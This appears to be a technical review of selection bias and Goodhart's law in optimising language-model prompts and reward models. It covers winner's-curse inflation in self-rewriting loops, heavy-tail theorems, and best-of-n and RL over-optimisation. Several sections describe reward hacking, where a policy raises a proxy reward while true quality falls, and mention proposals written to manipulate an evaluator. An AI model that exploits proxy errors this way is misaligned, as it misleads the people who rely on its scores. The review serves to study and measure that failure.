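De la Pena and colleagues describe selection bias as mainly a small-sample phenomenon. The bias in accuracy does shrink as the test gets longer, but the excess number of correct answers keeps growing as long as the candidates are equally good. If one candidate is truly better, the others eventually have little chance of outscoring it, and the premiums fall faster.

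### Loops that keep an edit if it scores better

The calculations so far apply to a test that is used only once to choose a winner. But many programs that improve language models, like SkillOpt, choose repeatedly using the same items, and each accepted version becomes the one that the next has to beat.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this process with models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model received its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored them on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items. Under the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, the best new version replaced the current one whenever it scored higher. Hu and Tang estimated how good the instructions really were using 600 items held out from selection.

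Most of the experiments used small Qwen2.5 models and ran for up to 20 generations. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), identifying what a bank customer wants (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average later rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the new versions changed these figures little.

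Small selection sets could not reliably reject the harmful rewrites. The variances that Hu and Tang report imply that the noise in one rewrite's measured gain had a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 11 points with 16 items and 1 to 3 points with 256. All four rewrites were compared with the same current instruction, so the errors in their measured gains were correlated, at about 0.40 to 0.56. With 16 items, 1% to 51% of the best rewrite's measured lead over its generation's average was real.

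Requiring a rewrite to beat the current version increases the error in the measured gains of accepted rewrites. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 8 points and the noise in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 8 points. The measured gain is right on average, but the loop accepts the rewrite only when that gain is above zero. Accepted rewrites of this kind appear to gain 4 points on average, which is 12 more than their true change of −8.

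Such errors can make a loop steadily worse while every accepted edit appears to improve it. Suppose the loop tests four rewrites on fresh items in each generation, and every rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points. With 16 items, the noise in a measured gain has a standard deviation of 8 points, and half of its variance is shared across the rewrites. Under Hu and Tang's model, the loop would accept a rewrite in about 54% of generations and lose an average of 2.7 points per generation. With 256 items, it would accept a rewrite in only about 2% of generations.

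### How far the final scores were off

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before running the main study, which covered four combinations of model and task with eight runs of each. When the selection set had 16 items, the final instruction scored between 13 and 20 points higher on it than on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, greedy loops with 16 items raised the selection-set score by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

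Larger selection sets made the reports more accurate, but they did not always lead to better instructions. Increasing the set from 16 to 256 items raised the held-out gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, larger sets brought no clear improvement, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that already worked well. They tested the prompt optimizer GEPA too, starting from its own best program. The table compares gains on the selection set with held-out gains, in points.

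| Search | Task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting loop | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Rewriting loop | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 selection items, GEPA's reported gains were far too high, but its held-out gains were no worse than with 256, probably because smaller tests let it search more widely. In another comparison with a fixed budget, GEPA built 91 programs with 16 items and only 9 with 256. MIPROv2, an optimizer that chooses from a largely fixed set of instructions, did not have this advantage. On TREC, it gained 11.4 held-out points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16. A small selection set can therefore be reasonable for searching, as long as nobody treats its scores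 as a measure of progress.

### Lock-in

Hu and Tang suggest that reusing a selection set can also make a loop more conservative, an effect they call lock-in. The current instruction was selected partly because chance raised its score on those particular items. Unless chance also raises a new version's score, that version has to be good enough to beat the inflated one.

Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 70%, and a rewrite with unrelated errors has a true accuracy of 75%. If the current instruction got 11 of the 16 items right, the rewrite beats it 63% of the time. If it was lucky and got 13 right, the rewrite beats it only 20% of the time. A lucky score also makes worse rewrites less likely to win. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% would beat a score of 13 only 5% of the time, compared with 29% for a score of 11.

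The results fit this explanation, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. When an edit replaced an instruction that had itself won an earlier comparison, its gain was overstated by an average of 5.2 points with 16 items, compared with 9.7 points predicted for fresh items. With 64 items, it was overstated by 1.9 points, compared with 3.7 predicted. Another possible cause is that later rewrites share some of the current instruction's errors. Hu and Tang drew a new selection set in every generation in only one setting, with three runs, and the final gain did not increase.

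### Stricter rules for accepting edits

Since most rewrites are harmful, it seems sensible to demand more than a higher score. If the noise is independent, the true effects of rewrites are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the noise in a gain has standard deviation e, then an accepted edit has a positive expected effect only if its measured gain exceeds

−μe²/s².

For later rewrites on TREC, Hu and Tang's pilot runs gave μ = −9.4 points and s = 7.1 points for the smaller model. The cutoff would be about 12 points with e = 8, but less than 1 point with e = 2, which is more typical of 256 items.

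Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules over whole runs, and none reliably beat greedy acceptance. One used pilot data to estimate each rewrite's true effect, allowing for correlated errors, and accepted the best rewrite only if both its estimated effect and its measured gain were positive. With 16 items, it ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (standard error 1.1). Another rule chose a winner on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). Requiring a statistically significant improvement did worst on TREC, where it lost 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.

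The same kind of rule improved single decisions on fresh items, mainly by accepting fewer edits. Over a whole run, lock-in may already have some of the same effect, in which case a stricter rule would mostly block useful edits. Stricter rules also don't fix the basic problem, because each edit is still judged on items used for earlier choices.

### Measuring progress on unused items

Hu and Tang's remedy is to leave the loop unchanged and measure its progress separately. They scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 16-item loop uses to score its candidates. The separate scoring removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

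An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains, so a single check of this size cannot show whether a loop has improved an instruction by a few points. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, about 500 items would be needed to reduce it to 2 points. Hu and Tang recommend that studies report the held-out gain and its standard error alongside the score used for selection.

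The loop's own records are only a partial substitute. Hu and Tang used the spread among the rewrites to estimate how much of each accepted gain was real, which largely removed the average error across 151 runs with 16 items. Within individual settings, however, the average error in the corrected gains still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The rewrites share part of their error, which can't be detected by comparing them with each other.

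Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose SIREN, a protocol for searches that reuse benchmark items. It estimates how well the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying a winner would do on fresh data at a given search budget. After the search, the evaluator freezes a shortlist of candidates and splits the items many times. In each split, the evaluator uses one part to pick a winner from the shortlist and the other part to score it.

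SIREN measures uncertainty with a bootstrap that gives each item a random weight, which shows how much the result depends on the particular items. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the resulting confidence intervals are valid for several search budgets at once if the shortlist is fixed and small changes in the scores cause only small changes in the selection. Simply picking the top score does not meet the second condition, so the proof needs a smoother selection rule. In tests on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the winner's own score could be too optimistic, and reporting it could change which system a developer would deploy.

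Repeated splitting uses every item for both selection and scoring, but never for both in the same split, so it is useful when there are too few items to set some aside permanently. It corrects for the final choice from the shortlist, but not for earlier choices. If dozens of rounds of editing have adapted every candidate on the shortlist to the same items, all their scores may be inflated in every split, and measuring that inflation requires new items.

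## Separating the winner's true value from its noise

When candidates differ in true value, the winner is likely to be both better and luckier than average. How much each contributes to its score depends on how widely the true values and the noise vary, how heavy their tails are, and whether the noise is related to the true values.

### The regression formula

Suppose that the true values are normal with standard deviation τ, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and independent of them. Measure everything from the candidates' mean true value, so that this mean is 0. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences:

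h² = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The expected true value of a candidate with score S is h²S. To see why, define the remainder R = μ − h²S, where μ is the true value. Its covariance with the score is τ² − h²(τ² + σ²), which is 0. Normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the scores carry no information about R. Picking the highest score therefore leaves the winner's remainder at its average of 0, and

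expected true value of the winner = h² × winner's score.

The rest of the score, a share of 1 − h², is expected inflation.

With 100 candidates and τ = σ = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Since h² is ½, half of this is true value and half is inflation, about 1.77 each.

| Candidates | Average winning score | Winner's true value | Winner's inflation | True value of the best candidate |
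|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

A larger search finds a better winner, but the winner's score also overstates its true value by more. In general, the winner's true value averages κₙτh and its inflation averages κₙσ√(1 − h²), so both grow in proportion to κₙ. When the noise and the true values are both normal, a larger search never lowers the winner's expected true value.

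The formula gives an average, and the true values of individual winners vary around it with a standard deviation of τ√(1 − h²), or 0.71 here, so a winner with a score of 3.55 has a true value between about 0.4 and 3.2 in 95% of cases.

Reliability can be low in practice. *SAGE* (2026) applies the same formula to a search for better prompts. The prompts' true effects had an estimated mean of +1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the measured effects had an average standard error of 3.05%, so reliability was about 0.28. A prompt with a measured gain of 6% would then have an expected true gain of 1.02 + 0.28 × 4.98, or about 2.4%.

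If every candidate's score has normally distributed noise with the same variance, the top scorer is still the best pick. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) notes that the expected true value then rises with the score, whatever the distribution of true values.

### When the best candidate is clearly ahead

The regression formula averages over many possible sets of true values. In any particular set, inflation depends on how far the best candidate leads the others. The table compares Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three candidates worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ with the regression formula's figures for three normally distributed true values with the same average gaps. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.

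| Gap (Δ) | Chance that the best candidate wins | Average inflation, fixed gaps | Average inflation, random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 2.4 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

With fixed gaps, inflation almost disappears once the best candidate is three standard deviations of noise ahead. By then the third candidate hardly matters, and the average inflation is close to the figure for two candidates,

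0.56σ × exp(−Δ²/4σ²).

When the gaps between true values are random, inflation falls only in proportion to 1/τ for large τ, because the top two true values are sometimes close together even when the values are widely spread. Someone who knows only that the candidates vary a lot should therefore expect more inflation than someone who knows that one candidate is far ahead.

### Unequal noise favours the most uncertain candidates

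The blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The evaluator estimates how many lives programmes save per million dollars. True effects are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. Fifteen programmes are "grounded", with noise of standard deviation 50, and fifteen are "speculative", with noise of standard deviation 200. Speculative programmes are no better on average, but one of them has the highest estimate 93% of the time.

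The regression formula explains the result:

| | Grounded | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average score of the top programme | 194 | 388 |
| Average true value of that programme | 155 | 78 |

The best-looking speculative programme appears twice as good as the best-looking grounded one but is actually half as good. In the simulation, choosing the programme with the higher estimate selected the worse of the two about 70% of the time. Multiplying each estimate by its reliability gives the programme's expected true value. Ranking by that value selected the grounded programme 90% of the time and the better one 75% of the time.

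As titotal stresses, reliability depends on the ratio of the two spreads, not on the noise alone. If the speculative programmes' true effects had a standard deviation of 400, their reliability would also be 0.8, and their high estimates would be just as credible.

Some rules subtract a penalty for noise instead of multiplying by a reliability. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier proposal to pick the candidate with the largest S − cσ, where c is fixed. No single c reproduces the ranking by expected true value in titotal's example. A speculative estimate of 400 is worth as much as a grounded estimate of 100, which requires c = 2, but a speculative 800 is worth as much as a grounded 200, which requires c = 4. For cases where the distribution of true values is unknown, the paper proposes a threshold rule that guarantees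 a constant fraction of what a chooser who knew every true value would get, provided that not too many candidates have extremely large noise.

### When a very high score stops being good news

With normal noise, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. This can fail when the noise has a heavy tail, as a simple model shows. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, suppose that half of all firms have high skill, worth 1, and half have low skill, worth 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus luck. Among firms that perform above some level c, the odds of high skill are

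P(luck > c − 1)/P(luck > c),

because a skilled firm needs one unit less luck. The table gives the resulting share of skilled firms for three kinds of luck. The Cauchy distribution is Student's t with one degree of freedom, and its tail is a power law with exponent 1.

| Performance above | Normal | Exponential | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 55% |
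| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 53% |

With normal luck, the advantage of needing one unit less luck to reach c grows as c rises. With exponential luck, the advantage stays the same. With Cauchy luck it fades, because a firm is almost as likely to gain at least 10 units from luck as at least 9. Among the top 1% of performers, about 95% are skilled if luck is normal and only 51% if it is Cauchy. Under Cauchy luck, a firm chosen at random from the top third is more likely to be skilled than one chosen from the top 1%.

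Denrell and colleagues prove that the share of skilled firms returns to one half at very high performance if and only if luck is long-tailed, meaning that P(luck > c + y)/P(luck > c) tends to 1 as c grows, for every positive y. Lognormal and power-law luck are both long-tailed. They simulated an industry of 50 firms in which the worst 10% were replaced every period. When each firm kept its initial Cauchy luck for life, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards one half. When luck was redrawn every period, the share kept rising. Several moderately hard tests with fresh noise can therefore identify good candidates when one extreme score cannot.

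### The heavy-tail and light-tail theorems

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extend this to continuous true values in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Two of the three had made the argument earlier in a series of blog posts, with the proofs in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The 2024 paper models selection as keeping only candidates that score at least t, and examines how their average true value changes as t rises.

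Their first theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the true values and that:

- the true values have a finite mean;
- the noise is subexponential, so that for two independent draws, P(ε₁ + ε₂ > x)/P(ε > x) tends to 2;
- the tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter, so that tᵖP(μ > t)/P(ε > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates. For power-law noise with exponent 2, the third condition holds if the true values are normally distributed or follow a power law with an exponent above 3.

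The proof starts from the distribution of true values among the selected candidates. The density at true value v is proportional to

f(v) × P(noise > t − v),

where f is the ordinary density of true values. Kwa and colleagues divide the possible true values into four regions, using a margin that grows slowly with t:

1. True values far below zero contribute little, because they are rare to begin with.
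2. Near zero, the tail of the noise is so flat that P(noise > t − v) is almost the same for every v, so selection leaves the distribution unchanged.
3. Between the margin and t minus the margin, both the true value and the noise would have to be fairly large. With subexponential noise, a large total almost always comes from one extreme term, so this is unlikely.
4. Above that, the true value reaches t almost unaided, which is much rarer than the noise doing so.

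Nearly all the selected candidates therefore come from the second region, where selection has no effect.

The other theorem covers light noise. If P(noise > t + 1)/P(noise > t) tends to 0, and the true values have a finite mean and no upper limit, then the average true value of the selected candidates grows without limit. The ratio tends to 0 for normal noise. The same ratio determines whether the noise's own maximum concentrates in the absolute sense.

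Exponential noise falls between the two theorems. Raising v by 1 multiplies P(noise > t − v) by the same factor at every t, so the distribution of true values among selected candidates stops changing as t grows. If the true values are normal, their average among these candidates levels off at τ²/σ. With τ = σ = 1, that average never exceeds 1, whereas with normal noise the expected true value at a score of 10 would be 5.

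Heavy tails are a problem only when they are in the noise. If the true values are subexponential instead and the noise has a much lighter tail, the average noise returns to 0 at very high scores, so an extreme winner's score is almost entirely true value.

Selection does no worse than choosing at random in any of these cases. The probability that the noise exceeds t − v never falls as v rises, so selecting for high scores can only shift the selected candidates towards higher true values. This guarantee requires the noise to be independent of the true values. In Arbital's example of ten actions, the bad actions had much noisier estimates, and choosing the highest score usually led to a loss. "Catastrophic" in the paper's title means only that selection brings no improvement in the limit.

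### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead measure a proxy's failure by the correlation between score and true value among candidates in the top fraction α of scores. If the correlation approaches zero as α shrinks, pushing the score higher becomes useless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the correlation becomes negative, pushing the score higher does harm, and they call this a strong Goodhart's law.

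If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, the correlation becomes exactly zero once the cutoff is high enough. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the average true value levels off at about 0.90.

Power-law noise produces the strong form. With an exponent of 2.5, noise draws above a high level x average x + x/1.5. Suppose the cutoff is a score of 10. A candidate worth 0 needs noise of at least 10 to pass, and such candidates that pass have an average score of 16.7. A candidate worth 1 needs noise of at least 9, and those that pass have an average score of 16. Among candidates that pass, worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of the candidates that pass increases, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the average for all candidates.

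However, selection can succeed even when the correlation is near zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation also tends to zero with normal noise, though so slowly that they call this a very weak Goodhart's law. With τ = σ = 1, the correlation is 0.71 among all candidates, 0.38 among the top 10% and 0.30 among the top 1%, while the average true value in these groups rises from 0 to 1.24 to 1.88. The correlation falls because the selected scores lie close together, so the differences between them reveal little about true value.

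This also limits a rule of thumb from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who suggest that when the correlation between score and true value is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With ρ = 0.99, that threshold is the top 14%. But the rule's accuracy depends on the tails of the distributions. It is far too cautious for normal noise, and in their example with power-law noise and true values with a lighter power-law tail, the harm began only around the top one in four million.

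They could not analyse lognormal noise mathematically, but their numerical results suggested that the average true value might rise, fall and then rise to a new high. If true values are bounded, any such second rise must end, because lognormal noise is subexponential and the heavy-tail theorem then implies that the average eventually returns to its ordinary level.

### Training with a penalty for unusual behaviour

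Developers also optimise a proxy when they train a language model to raise its score from a reward model. They usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, hoping to stay where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail if the rewards have a heavy tail. For any target, however high, some trained model then has an average reward above it and a divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero.

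The method slightly increases the probability of extremely high rewards. Suppose the original model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x². One answer in a million then has a reward above 1,000, and those rewards average 2,000. Raising their frequency to 1% adds about 20 to the average reward, with a divergence of only 0.08. Raising the frequency of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, with a divergence of about 0.00015. If rewards are instead exponential with mean 1, raising the frequency of rewards above 1,000 to 1% adds about 10, but the divergence is about 9.9 because the original model almost never produces such rewards.

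If the true value has a light tail, its average cannot change much when the divergence is tiny, so the average reward can grow without limit while the answers get no better. This part of the argument doesn't require independence, which *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same result, calls the weakest part of the earlier argument about thresholds. The theorem shows only that such models exist, not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together.

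With light-tailed, independent errors and no upper limit on true value, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. The best policy for a penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β), which equals exp(true value/β) times exp(noise/β). If true value and noise are independent, the noise does not affect how the true values shift. When both are normal, with variances τ² and σ², the average true value rises by τ²/β, exactly as it would with a perfect reward model, and the average noise rises by σ²/β.

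Kwa and colleagues then tested the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. The smaller model's rewards looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Starling's rewards on 16,000 texts written by a language model also looked approximately normal. A direct search for text that Starling would rate highly didn't find a way to raise the average reward much with only a small divergence. Using the best text it found in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35.

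This is moderate evidence against heavy-tailed errors in those two models. The samples contain little information about errors rarer than one in 30,000, and the direct search covered only a small part of the possible texts. The result is also puzzling, because other researchers have found that optimising a reward model too hard makes answers worse, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true values. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true values.

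### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a proxy can fail. In one of them, regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as the true value plus normal noise, which is the model behind the regression formula. They consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable with any inexact measure.

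In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. This can happen because someone fitted too simple a model to ordinary cases. A straight line may describe the observed range well and be badly wrong outside it. It can also happen because the world itself works differently there. For example, an instrument may underestimate wind speeds beyond those it was built for, so the usual relationship between measured wind and damage no longer holds. (Their other two categories, causal and adversarial Goodhart, involve intervening in the system or facing people with different goals.)

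The heavy-tail theorem is about regressional Goodhart, and critics have objected that extremal failures are more worrying. An expert's approval may be a good guide to the quality of ordinary research proposals, but not of one written to manipulate the expert. The error is then largest where the proposal is worst, so it is not independent of the proposal's true quality. Thomas and Kwa agreed that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, but replied that they had wanted to isolate the regressional kind, and that it was more surprising for selection to fail even when errors and true values are unrelated.

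Replacing independence with a weaker assumption is difficult. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true values are standard normal, and the noise is normal with variance 4 for true values between −1 and 1 but zero for all others. The noise averages zero and has a light tail at every true value. Yet nearly all very high scores come from candidates with true values between −1 and 1, because noise can lift them far above what the others reach on true value alone. As the score needed for selection rises, the average true value of the selected candidates tends to 1, because within that range a better candidate needs less noise to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. Either way, the average stops rising, whereas it would grow without limit if the best candidates had the same noise as the rest instead of being measured perfectly.

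In a discussion of the KL result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one participant concluded that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing". That is too pessimistic for normal distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi's *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. If true values have variance a, the noise has variance b, and their covariance is c, the regression formula still holds with

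(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

in place of h². The numerator is the covariance between true value and score, and the denominator is the variance of the scores.

The expected true value rises with the score when this ratio is positive, which is the benign case, and falls as the score rises when the ratio is negative, in which case Goodhart's law is strong. This sense of "strong" is stricter than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's because it concerns the true value itself, not just a correlation among the top scores.

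Suppose the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true values, so the variances are a = 1 for the true values and b = 4 for the noise. If the two are uncorrelated, each extra point of score raises the expected true value by 0.2. At a correlation of −0.5, an extra point makes no difference, and at −0.75 it lowers the expected true value by 0.25. Higher scores predict lower true values only when the covariance c is below −a, which can happen only if the noise varies more than the true values do. The scores alone can be used to estimate only their total variance, a + b + 2c, so estimating the ratio (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) requires some candidates whose true values are known.

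Noise can do far more harm when it is heavy-tailed and its distribution depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the noise has the same mean and variance at every true value but a heavier tail for worse candidates. The average true value of candidates scoring above a cutoff then falls without limit as the cutoff rises.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, with a proxy that underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score had a true value of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. This is a toy model, but it shows that the winner can be far from the best even when the overall correlation is high.

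A proxy can also fail without any noise, if raising it uses up resources that other goals need. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two goods, x and y, whose true value is x + y. Resources limit the combinations to those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither good can be negative. If the proxy measures only x, maximising it pushes x up to about 4.25 and y down to 0. This lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25 when we start with 3 of each good, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 when we start with 2 of each, although the best available combination is worth 6.64. Whether maximising the proxy does harm therefore depends partly on the true value at the start.

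## Deciding how many candidates to draw when the score is a proxy

With independent normal noise, drawing more candidates never makes the winner worse on average. A proxy's errors may not follow that pattern, and more candidates can then make the winner worse, so anyone who selects with a proxy has to decide when to stop. In best-of-n sampling, a developer can generate as many answers as the budget allows, and an extra answer never lowers the top score.

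It helps to convert the scores to percentiles, as with Best-of-Poisson sampling, so that ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile is at most u with probability uⁿ, so it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. With n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of answers by score 47% of the time, so a reward model that ranks typical answers well can still choose badly.

### How far selection moves the answers

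Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the winners and the model's ordinary answers. On the percentile scale, ordinary answers have density 1, so the divergence is the average logarithm of the winner's density:

ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u].

The quantity −ln u exceeds t when u is below e⁻ᵗ, which happens with probability e⁻ⁿᵗ. It therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so E[ln u] = −1/n and

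divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

In a 2022 post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI explains the divergence with a simpler kind of selection, in which someone keeps drawing answers until one falls in a chosen subset. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that subset's probability, so a divergence of 3 corresponds to drawing at random from the top 5% of answers. Best-of-n reaches a divergence of 3 at about n = 54, 5.91 at n = 1,000, and about 10 at n = 60,000.

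*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. A language model has a finite number of possible answers, so each answer covers an interval of percentiles. Merging percentiles into answers can reduce the difference between two distributions but cannot increase it.

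The formula is accurate for long free-form text, where the same answer rarely appears twice, but can be far too high for one-word answers. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, and one is better. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.02 when n is 100 and δ is one in a million.

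### The 2022 over-optimisation experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true value changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true values. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family.

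As n increased, the true value rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in true value closely followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at n = 54, the true value would return to its starting level at about n = 440,000. On this curve, drawing twice the best number of answers lowers the true value only slightly, though it takes more computing.

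Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the effect of data size. A larger answering model gained less from selection, but the true value of its answers peaked at almost the same divergence.

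Gao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning against the same proxies. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a safe limit on divergence for one method does not carry over to the other. They noted that independent normal noise could not explain the fall in true value, but their results do not identify what kind of error did. A reward model standing in for humans may also make different mistakes from real people.

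### When the true value turns only once

Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at score percentile u. The winner's average true value is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive the effect of one more answer:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

As in the earlier formula for the gain in the average top score, uⁿ(1 − u) is the chance that the new answer moves the winner from below percentile u to above it. Here dQ(u) is the change in true value at percentile u.

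Suppose Q rises up to some percentile u* and falls above it. Increasing n by one multiplies the weight at each percentile u by u. This multiplies the total gain, which comes from below u*, by at most u*, and the total loss, which comes from above u*, by at least u*. So once the losses outweigh the gains, they do so at every larger n, and the true value has at most one peak.

Khalaf and colleagues state this result for any bounded true value, but it does not always hold. Suppose answers scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles are worth 1, as are those above the 99.99th, and all others are worth 0. The winner's average value is 0.40 with one answer, 0.60 with three, 0.01 with fifty and 0.95 with 30,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. Their proof wrongly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. Gui and colleagues prove that, in general, V has no more turning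 points than Q.

If V has at most one turning point, it has one of four shapes. The names come from Khalaf and colleagues.

| Shape | Effect of a second answer | Effect of more answers at large n |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Helps | Helps |
| Reward hacking | Helps | Hurts |
| Reward grokking | Hurts | Helps |
| Immediate decline | Hurts | Hurts |

A small test can show whether drawing a second answer helps. What happens at large n depends on the highest-scoring answers, which a small test hardly samples. If only the top 0.1% of answers by score are misjudged, the winner is one of them 1% of the time with n = 10 and 63% of the time with n = 1,000.

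### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues call the n at the peak the hacking threshold, and their HedgeTune algorithm estimates it. The algorithm needs a calibration set of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a more capable reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request.

HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and estimates the true value at each one. It then finds the n at which a small increase neither helps nor hurts, by solving

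∫ Q(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

numerically and rounding the result. The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones. At n = 32, for example, increasing n slightly makes winners below about the 97th percentile rarer and those above it more common.

As an example, suppose the true value at percentile u is u − 0.16u¹⁰⁰. It rises until about the 97th percentile, where it is 0.96, and then drops to 0.84 at the very top. The winner's average is

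n/(n + 1) − 0.16n/(n + 100),

which peaks at n = 32 with a value of 0.931. It is 0.919 at n = 16 and 0.922 at n = 64, so a rough estimate of the peak is good enough here. At n = 1,000 it has fallen to 0.854.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on answers from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true values. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests. With some proxies, the true value of the selected answer rose and then fell as more candidates were drawn, and the method located a peak. Other proxies disagreed with the true values throughout, so the best choice was not to select at all.

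HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs true scores. It also chooses one n for a whole set of requests, although the best n may differ between them.

### The best correct answer against the best incorrect one

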